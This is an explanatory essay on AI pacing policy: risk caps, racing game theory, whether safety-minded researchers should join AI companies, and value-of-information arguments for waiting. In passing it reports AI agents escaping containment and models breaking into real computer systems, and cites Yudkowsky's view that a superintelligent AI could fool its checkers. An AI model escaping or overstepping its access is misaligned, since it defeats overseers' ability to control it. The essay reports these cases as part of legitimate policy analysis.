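Amodei does not estimate how much safer a delay of a year or two would make us. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why that estimate matters. Plans for pacing AI tend to set limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. Whether anyone can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is.

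The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has suggested the first kind of limit. It would cap the existential risk each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month, and outside assessors would judge the risk. This is less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed at 1% a month for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

In Gan's worked example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. Halving a number 5.8 times divides it by about 57, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the plan allows a delay of up to 12 more, which makes 30 months in all. Research must therefore halve the danger about every five months. The table shows what happens if it goes at that speed or half as fast:

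| Time research takes to halve the danger | Danger after 18 months | Danger after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4.7 times the cap | 0.9 times the cap |
| 10 months | 16 times the cap | 7 times the cap |

The delay is enough to meet the cap if halving takes five months, but if it takes ten, the final model is still seven times too dangerous at the deadline, and the developers have to break one promise or the other. This calculation makes the plan look better than it is, because it ignores the computing power that developers must set aside for building the model itself.

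Even in the second row, the delay cuts the risk by more than half. Someone who expects research to be slow could conclude that the delay is useful but too short, while someone else could accept the same figures and conclude that the model is too dangerous to build.

The 12-month limit partly reflects competition. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the leading developers stopped, a rival could catch up in about 12 months. The project also wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would require rivals to slow down too.

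### What if the others don't slow down?

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official giving the Trump administration's objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." People often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

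Here is a made-up version with two countries. The risk of a disaster that costs each country 100 is 10% if both race, 9% if only one slows down, and 4% if both do. Slowing down costs a country 2. If only one country races, it gains a lead worth 5, and the other loses 5. The table gives the expected result for Mira's country:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's country slows down | −4 − 2 = −6 | −9 − 2 − 5 = −16 |
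| Mira's country races | −9 + 5 = −4 | −10 |

Racing gives the better result in both columns, so both countries race and end up with −10 when they could have had −6. Mira and Jonas might both be right about the precaution if Mira is thinking of an agreement between the two countries, which would lower the risk to 4%, and Jonas is thinking of one country acting alone, which would lower it to 9%.

The result changes if a lead is worth only 1. A country that races alone then gets −8, which is worse than the −6 it would get by slowing down too, so neither country would want to break an agreement as long as it trusted the other to keep it. With these figures, racing alone is better than slowing down too only if a lead is worth more than 3. A country whose leaders think AI is safe would see little reason to slow down in any case, so persuading a rival of the danger can matter as much as monitoring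 its chips.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) applies game theory to the decision to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. He also argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. Tables like this one are therefore useful for seeing what an argument depends on, but not for predicting what China or the United States will do.

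There are some signs that companies would accept an agreement. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei that the pace should be slower. OpenAI had also paused its model training after its agents escaped. But it is easy to support a slower pace in general, and *Pacing the Frontier* says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

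An agreement between countries looks harder. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that a slowdown might be harder to agree on than the nuclear treaties between the Cold War powers. But Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is far from an agreed limit on the pace of AI development, but it could help each side learn what the other is worried about.

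### Slowing down or stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a narrower claim than some readers assume. *The title is reasonable* explains that "it" means an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. The book doesn't claim that anyone will build such a system soon, and Yudkowsky and Soares see some hope in narrow AI for medical research. A ban that allowed medical AI would keep more of the benefits that Amodei cares about.

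Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligent AI could fool the people checking it, or do harm from inside a test environment. If he is right, regulating development would only delay disaster slightly. An extra year or two of research would help only if it solved a problem he considers extremely hard. Enforcing a ban could be dangerous too, which Yudkowsky has openly accepted. He has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

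These people start from different estimates of the risk, so it is easier to compare what share of it they think would remain if AI were slowed down. Only the supporter in the 2025 discussion gave a figure, so the other entries are rough interpretations of what people have argued.

| Who | Precaution | Share of the original risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose | A pause | Probably more than 100% |
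| The opponent in 2025 | A one-year pause | Almost 100% |
| The supporter in 2025 | A well-timed two-year pause | 50–67% |
| Amodei | An extra year or two, through coordination | Far less than 100% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Regulated development | Almost 100% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A ban that holds | Close to 0% |

Suppose they all put the original risk at 10%, the loss at 100 and the cost of their precaution at 2. Each precaution would then be worthwhile if it left less than 80% of the original risk. Belrose and the opponent should reject theirs, while Amodei and the supporter should accept theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares should reject regulated development and accept a ban. In reality, a lasting ban would cost far more than a short pause, so its supporters also need to believe that the original risk is high or that the loss would be enormous.

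Surveys of AI researchers don't usually separate these positions. In a 2024 University College London survey of more than 4,200 researchers, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, but about four in ten disagreed with developing it as quickly as possible and only 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so we can't use the two results to measure how far opinion moved. A majority for "slowing or stopping" can also include both researchers who think two more years would make AI safe and researchers who think the extra time would make almost no difference.

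## Should someone who fears catastrophe work at an AI company?

In one week of September 2026, three researchers with similar fears about AI made different choices. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger stayed. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

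### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years on this kind of research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He thought that rushing to make superintelligence safe would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

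The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence do what people intend, and was not clearly on track to have one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He thought the models now on sale posed little danger. His main worry was AI that improves itself faster than people can follow (Megyn Kelly, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe*, 2026).

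The two men might not give the same number. Coxon's posts contain no estimate of his own, only the claim that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Three days later, TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reported that he saw a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years if AI companies didn't get things under control. TMZ did not quote him directly on this. If the report is accurate, his figure assumes that the companies fail to act, while Hubinger's "above 10%" is a lower limit with no such assumption.

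They don't seem to have disagreed much about Anthropic's behaviour either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo concluded from this that the disagreement had never been about the facts. That goes too far, because it is a question of fact whether the world is safer with a particular person working at Anthropic.

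The answer may also differ from one person to the next. Coxon's research helped make models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safe. If both men wanted only to lower the risk, Coxon could correctly conclude that his work was raising it and Hubinger that his was lowering it.

The effect of someone leaving also depends on who replaces them. If Anthropic could quickly hire someone as good as Coxon, his departure would slow the company very little. If it replaced Hubinger with someone equally skilled and equally worried, the loss to safety would also be small.

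### The argument for staying

The case for working at an AI company despite fearing what it builds usually goes like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence even if this company or this person refuses to.
2. What matters is therefore how much the company or person changes the risk, not how large the risk is.
3. A careful company among the leaders makes the risk smaller, and so does a safety researcher who works there.

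According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because they fear "less responsible" competitors. This is roughly the first premise. He also mentioned commercial pressure, which explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't justify it.

Amodei has long defended the third premise with the idea of a "race to the top". If a leading company adopts a good safety practice, its rivals may have to copy it to keep customers and staff and satisfy governments. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. This fits the idea, but governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

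To lead a race to the top, a company has to keep building some of the most powerful models in the world, because rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. Building these models puts pressure on rivals to build faster, which people who fear a race want to avoid.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained his reasons for joining in November 2025. He was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in the disaster.

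Carlsmith did not think that better medicine or faster growth could justify building superintelligence with so little understanding of how to make it safe. He thought even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The only good reason he saw for building it was that somebody else might do so anyway. He wrote that in a wiser and better-coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try.

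He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading company can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, show governments evidence of danger, and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He weighed this against Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he admitted that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff might have done other useful work instead. He was less sure of his conclusion than he wanted to be.

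But he was willing to work for a company that did more harm than good, as long as his own work there did good. People who join an organisation usually strengthen what it already does, so he accepted that joining a harmful one is usually harmful. He thought some people's work could be an exception, and named Hubinger as someone who seemed right to be at Anthropic.

Carlsmith also said he would take it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing in public as much as he wanted to. If he decided that joining had been a mistake, he hoped simply to admit it and leave. He thought the most likely reason was that he could do better work elsewhere.

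None of these conditions is a level of risk. This fits the argument for staying, because someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 30% may think safety research has become more urgent. So critics can't expect to change such a person's mind just by showing that AI is more dangerous.

One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith agreed that restraining AI development was extremely important, but he did not want to rely on it alone, and he thought people inside the companies could help bring it about. He chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his other options, so readers can't check the comparison he said mattered most.

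### Would the company stop if it had to?

The argument for staying is weaker if the company would carry on regardless of what its safety researchers found. Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company did, and perhaps switch to advocacy and safety research that it shared freely. He wished he were more confident that it would. He was also wary of any argument for the company that depended on it doing good when this would severely damage its business.

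In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic stopped and called on others to do the same. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said the decision did not depend on capability. If there were strong evidence that an extremely capable AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say "I don't want to be a part of this" and turn to safety research.

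Karnofsky found the cases in between much harder. If an AI might be able to take over and might want to, he would ask what a pause would achieve. Announcing one might shock governments into regulating AI, or persuade other companies to stop too. Or everyone might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. He thought the decision would depend on this political judgement, and that no test of a model's abilities could settle it in advance.

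In February 2026 Anthropic moved towards the same position. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. The company dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

This is the argument for staying, applied to a company instead of a person. If it is sound, a promise to stop regardless of what others do could make the world more dangerous. But the promise let employees and the public know in advance when the company would stop, and made it embarrassing for the company to find a reason not to. A case-by-case judgement can't do that. And if rivals copy each other's safety policies, as people who hope for a race to the top expect, they can also copy a weaker one.

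Anthropic has since taken some steps in the other direction. It paused some of its tests after its models broke into real computer systems, and according to Huamani, it said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". These steps require much less sacrifice than dropping out of the race would, so they are only weak evidence of what the company would do if it had to choose between safety and staying in the race.

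Coxon accused Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. If its racing adds more risk than its safety work removes, the third premise of the argument for staying is false for the company, though it could still be true for some of its employees.

### The argument for leaving

People who think worried researchers should leave make several arguments, most of them about consequences. One is that the researchers speed up the race. This is clearest for people like Coxon, but safety researchers may speed it up too, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask. Carlsmith thought some people in AI safety had worried too much about this, though he granted that there were arguments on both sides.

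He took the concentration of talent more seriously. If most safety researchers work for one company, governments and nonprofits have fewer to hire, and the researchers may all make the same mistakes. He admitted that he was making this problem slightly worse by joining Anthropic.

Another argument against joining is that respected researchers lend a company credibility. If people who fear extinction are willing to work at Anthropic, outsiders may assume it has the danger under control. Carlsmith published his essay partly to prevent this, by saying exactly how far his approval went.

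Resigning can undo some of the effect. Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, so nobody could easily accuse him of trying to raise their value, though he still had shares in OpenAI. But Hubinger's reply was powerful because he had not resigned. Critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products sound impressive, but they can't as easily dismiss the head of alignment science as a salesman when he says that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

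The argument that working at an AI company can distort a person's judgement is harder to answer. Employees spend their days with colleagues who believe in the company, and many of them will be rich if it succeeds. Carlsmith planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with him and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. When a critic asked online why he would accept shares at all, he said the conflict of interest was real. He would accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and would give them up later if that seemed right.

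Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that the shares hardly affected their decisions. They thought their friends, their status and a secure job were more likely to bias them. Someone pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to take their word for it.

Hubinger and Marks both say openly that their employer's technology could kill everyone, but that doesn't rule out bias. A biased person can estimate the risk honestly and still overestimate how much they are helping, which is much harder to check.

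A company's view of its own accidents can also be hard to check. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Anthropic said in July that three break-ins by its models were mostly operational failures, because testers had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. The first explanation was more comfortable for the company, but it published the second as well. Artem Dinaburg, an outside security expert, still described the incidents so far as security problems, so people with nothing to gain from Anthropic can also favour the less alarming explanation.

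### A hundredth of a percentage point

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10.00% if Mira turns down a safety job at an AI company. Taking the job might reduce the risk to 9.99%, or raise it to 10.01% by helping the company race its competitors. Mira is a consequentialist, so she judges actions only by their results. Jonas is considering an identical job but believes he has a duty not to take part in imposing such a risk on people.

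| Risk if they take the job | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 9.99% | Takes it | Refuses |
| 10.00% | Doesn't mind | Refuses |
| 10.01% | Refuses | Refuses |

If Mira's work changes the risk by just a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves or loses 800,000 lives on average, since that is one ten-thousandth of 8 billion people. What she should do therefore depends on whether her work lowers or raises the risk, while Jonas refuses in every row.

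Mira will never know the sign for certain. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would lower the risk and a 40% chance that she would raise it, the expected change is

0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.4 × 0.01 = −0.002 percentage points,

which is still worth 160,000 lives. She should take the job unless she could do more good elsewhere. If a job at a government agency would lower the risk by 0.003 points, she should go there instead, even though the company job would also help.

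Nobody could detect such a small effect, even afterwards, so Mira can rely only on arguments, and a slight bias can do a lot of damage. She should refuse if an honest assessment would give her a 45% chance of lowering the risk, but if her salary and her friends bias that estimate up to 55%, she will accept, and later evidence is unlikely to correct her.

Looking at one person at a time can also hide what a group could do. Here is another made-up example, about a company with 50 safety researchers:

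| What happens | Risk |
|---|---|
| The company never existed, or closes now | 8.0% |
| The company carries on with its safety researchers | 10.0% |
| The company carries on without them | 10.5% |

Each researcher lowers the risk by 0.01 points, so each is right to stay if the others will stay and the company will carry on regardless, even though the company makes the world more dangerous. Carlsmith thought that taking the job could still be right in this situation.

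But suppose all 50 could resign together, and that this might force the company to close. If the chance of that is P, the risk after they resign is 10.5 − 2.5 × P per cent, which is below 10% if P is more than one in five. A researcher who considers only their own resignation would miss this. Coxon was in effect asking other researchers to consider what they could achieve together when he urged them not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

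Carlsmith considered a version of this argument for whole companies. If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should do what it wishes they would all do, and stop. He rejected this because some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice would not be tied to theirs. This reply is weaker for researchers inside one company, who know each other and can discuss what to do together.

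### A duty not to take part

Jonas's position is older than AI. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the research more enthusiastically. A consequentialist would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse.

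Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on everyone without their consent.
2. Companies that are racing to build superintelligence are doing this.
3. It is wrong to take part in a serious wrong, even if it would happen anyway.

Carlsmith comes close to accepting the first two. He thought no private company should be able to expose everyone alive to such a danger, and wrote that people who choose to work at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause the disaster. He still had a fairly strong intuition that some people were right to work at AI companies, but he gave no argument that would refute the opposite intuition.

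The main objection to the duty is that following it can lead to more deaths. If Jonas would have lowered the risk from 10% to 9.99%, his refusal leads to 800,000 more deaths on average, and it is hard to tell those people that avoiding complicity was worth their lives. He could answer that he doesn't trust the figure, because everyone at an AI company can invent a similar one to excuse themselves. That is a sensible reason to follow a strict rule, but a consequentialist could follow the rule for the same reason. If Jonas believes in the duty itself, he has to refuse even when he is sure of the figure.

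Most people who accept such duties think the duties have limits. If Jonas alone could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, he would save 400 million lives on average, and few people would want him to refuse. Once he accepts that a large enough benefit would justify taking the job, he has to estimate how much difference he would make, just as Mira does. The duty then raises the benefit he requires before he takes it.

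People who accept the duty can also disagree about what counts as taking part. An engineer who thinks a nuclear plant should never have been built can still inspect its valves, and most people would not say the inspector is imposing the risk. Hubinger could accept all three premises and see his own job the same way. Coxon could not easily have seen his job that way, since pretraining is part of building what he feared. He may not object to every job connected with AI, though. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he has said he might work for an auditing or regulatory body.

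The comparison with an inspector is weaker if a safety team can only advise, because an inspector can usually get a plant shut down, or at least report it to someone who can. If the company also uses the team's work to launch more powerful models sooner, the team looks more like part of the construction crew. So before taking a safety job, someone who accepts the duty should ask whether the team could stop a launch.

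## When does doubt about the number justify waiting?

Suppose Mira and Jonas sit on a safety team that can stop a launch. Both put the risk of disaster at 10%, and both want the highest expected utility. They also agree that a successful launch has a utility of 1, a disaster has a utility of −5, and never launching has a utility of 0. They can launch today, or wait a year while researchers study the technology and then decide. Waiting reduces utility by 0.1.

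Mira thinks the outcome is pure chance, like the roll of a ten-sided die, so no study could help her predict it. Jonas thinks the technology is either safe or fatal. He is 90% sure it is safe, and he expects the study to show whether he is right.

For both of them, launching today is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

If Mira waits, she faces the same gamble a year later, which is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so she should launch today. If Jonas waits, he will launch only if the study finds the technology safe. Waiting is therefore worth

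0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.8

to him, twice as much as launching today. Their probability, values and decision rule are all the same, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree only about whether anyone can find out more.

### Why the spread matters

If the risk is p, launching is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5, or 1 − 6p. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Launching is worth 0.94 in the first case and −0.14 in the second, so the average is 0.4, the same as for someone who is sure the risk is 10%. For a single choice with no chance to learn, expected utility depends only on the average probability.

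A study changes this because people can call off the launch if the news is bad. The −0.14 becomes 0, and the average rises to 0.47. The increase of 0.07 is the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Everyone in this table puts the risk at 10% on average and expects a study to show which of their possibilities is true:

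| Belief about the risk | Launch today | Value of information | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% or 15%, equally likely | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Probably 0% (80% sure), otherwise 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Probably 0% (90% sure), otherwise 100% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The person in the second row has real doubts, but the study wouldn't help them. Launching is worthwhile at any risk below one in six, or about 17%, so they would launch whatever the study found. In the third row, the study could change the decision, but the gain is too small to make up for the delay. Doubt about the risk therefore isn't enough to justify waiting. The doubt has to extend to both sides of the break-even probability, and the research has to be able to reduce it.

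Doubt can also justify waiting instead of abandoning a project. If Mira and Jonas both put the risk at 20%, launching today is worth −0.2. Mira should abandon the technology. Jonas, who would now be 80% sure that it is safe, should wait for the study, because waiting is worth 0.7 to him.

People can sometimes learn more about a risk without delaying the work that creates it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, although he was less worried about extinction than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried". That is a good reason to investigate, but mathematicians can do so while companies go on building AI. Such uncertainty justifies delay only if the answer would otherwise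 come after a step that nobody can undo.

### Keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out why such steps matter by studying nature conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. It showed that a society expecting to learn more should lean towards choices that keep its options open, even if it is not averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

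In a made-up example, a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 10 in each of the next two decades. Left alone, the valley is worth 8 in the first decade. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 18, if biologists find something valuable there, or 0, if they don't.

Flooding the valley now is worth 20. A planner who forgets that the biologists will report back gives the valley its average value of 9 in the second decade. Since the reservoir is worth 10, the planner assumes that the government would flood the valley then anyway. Waiting seems to be worth only 8 + 10 = 18, so the planner floods it now. But the government could keep the valley if it turned out to be valuable and flood it otherwise, so waiting is really worth

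8 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 22.

Economists call the extra 4 the quasi-option value of leaving the valley alone. It exists because the government can flood the valley later but can't restore it once it's flooded. If flooding were reversible, the government should flood the valley at once and drain the reservoir if the biologists' news was good, for a total of 24.

According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), firms can delay most investments but largely can't recover the money once they have spent it. So a firm can be right to delay building a factory even if it expects the factory to be profitable.

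*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, industries can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some may be unable to switch back. Even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once a disaster seems unlikely.

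They also find that a faster-growing technology often calls for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When growth is fast, the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

People in this model learn just by watching. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 4%.

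### When better science calls for more caution now

Flooding a valley is an all-or-nothing choice, but many other risks require people to choose an amount, such as how much carbon to emit or how much of a possibly toxic product to use. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) asks whether people should use less of such a product now if they expect scientists to understand it better later.

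They compare two societies that face the same risk. In one, scientists will learn nothing new. In the other, research will push the estimate of the damage up or down before the next decision, although nobody can predict which. Each society consumes an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. A fraction d of the first amount remains harmful in the second period, and each harmful unit does damage x, which is unknown at first. Society chooses c₁ to maximise

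u(c₁) + the expected value of v(c₂ − x × (d × c₁ + c₂)),

and it chooses c₂ after seeing the research. Here u and v are the utilities of consumption now and later.

The prospect of research has two opposite effects on c₁. Better knowledge will let people match their later consumption to the danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice today. This is the wealth effect. The precautionary effect arises because people who act on research will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. This makes their future less predictable, and prudent people prepare for that by holding back now.

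The balance depends on the shape of v. Economists measure aversion to risk by A = −v″/v′, and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science calls for more caution now only if

P > 2A.

In the most common economic models, relative risk aversion is a constant, γ, the same measure that Jones used for the trade-off between wealth and extinction. At a consumption level of y, A is γ/y and P is (γ + 1)/y, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

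Many people don't meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and Jones worked with values from 1 to 3. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. If it is higher, extra consumption loses value quickly, so the prospect of being better off later greatly weakens the case for saving now. People who expect better science should then be *less* careful today, unless irreversibility gives them another reason for caution.

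In the paper's numerical example, each harmful unit does damage of either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal chances, and research will shift the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. If γ is 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the pollutant faster than it decays, the best level drops below 2. If γ is 2, the prospect of research raises the best level without that limit. With the limit, slightly better research can raise or lower it, depending on how good the research already is.

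Even P > 2A does not guarantee more caution for every kind of risk. For utility functions outside one family, Gollier and colleagues could always construct some cases that called for more caution and others that called for less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later found that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail to when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich treat ambiguity aversion as a separate possible reason for early caution.

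None of this changes Jonas's decision to wait. He can't launch a fraction of the technology this year, and the utilities of 1, 0 and −5 already reflect how he feels about each outcome. The condition matters more for a government choosing how fast to let people adopt something whose harms build up gradually.

### What if people can learn only by going ahead?

Jonas expects a study to answer his question before the launch. If he can answer it only by launching, waiting is worth 0.3 to him, as it is to Mira, and he should also launch today.

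In 2023, thousands of people called for a six-month pause in AI development. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), asked how much anyone would have learned from a six-month pause in social media in 2006. Social media's effects were hardly obvious then, and people were still arguing about them 17 years later.

Gans (2024) models this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The main difference from Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people discover harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

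Suppose that using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that people value the second period at 90% of the first. If the system is harmful, it also does damage of 5 in each period. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should use it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. Now suppose that using it fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that they can then stop. If the probability of harm is 30%, the expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But there is a 70% chance that they can safely carry on, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is 0.13, so they should use the system to find out whether it is harmful.

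The answer changes if they can't stop. Solving Gans's model with these numbers gives the best level of use in the first period:

| Probability of harm | If people can stop later | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Half |
| 30% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people could survive and respond to. The argument is strong for these harms, since researchers can't learn in a laboratory how a new system will affect a country's schools or elections. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use what people learned in the first period.

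Between these extremes, the value of trial and error depends on how large the errors are. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that the company's method of learning from each release "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The escape of OpenAI's agents taught people a lot and hurt nobody, but a later failure might do more harm.

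In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments, which could reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Jonas should welcome these experiments if a small failure would show him what a large one would be like, but they would help him much less if the danger appeared only at full scale.

### What if waiting can't be undone either?

Waiting leaves a government free to flood a valley later, but a society that pauses a technology might never return to it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that this would happen to AI. In wolajacy's view, recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. The post also claims that never building superintelligence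 would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

If there is a chance k that nobody ever restarts the project, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − k) − 0.1 to Jonas. That beats launching today only if k is below about 44%. So a one-in-three chance of losing the technology forever would not make him launch now, but an even chance would.

It is hard to say how large k would be for AI. Investors do scare easily, but cheaper chips would make it easier to start again, which is why other opponents of a pause worry about a compute overhang. The same pause can't be likely to lead to both outcomes, since developers would rush back in one and struggle to return in the other.

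Kolstad, an economist whose work Gollier and colleagues discuss, found a similar problem with pollution controls. A country that buys expensive equipment and then learns that the pollution is fairly harmless can't get its money back. If the precaution is harder to undo than the harm, the prospect of better science can be a reason to do less now.

People can sometimes design a precaution to be easier to undo. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading AI company stop training more capable models and resume if its rivals don't stop too. The company would move its researchers to safety and product work instead of dismissing them, so for a while it could either continue the pause or resume training. But Irving admits that the evidence about whether the pause was working would be ambiguous, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

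### What if the evidence comes too late?

Geoffrey Irving has spent almost a decade thinking about where AI is heading, at OpenAI, at DeepMind and then as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim this figure is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to last until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants them to pause AI development now.

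"Waiting" can mean delaying the technology or delaying the precaution. Jonas wants to learn more before launching the technology. Irving argues that people who want to learn more before restricting AI would learn it too late to use it.

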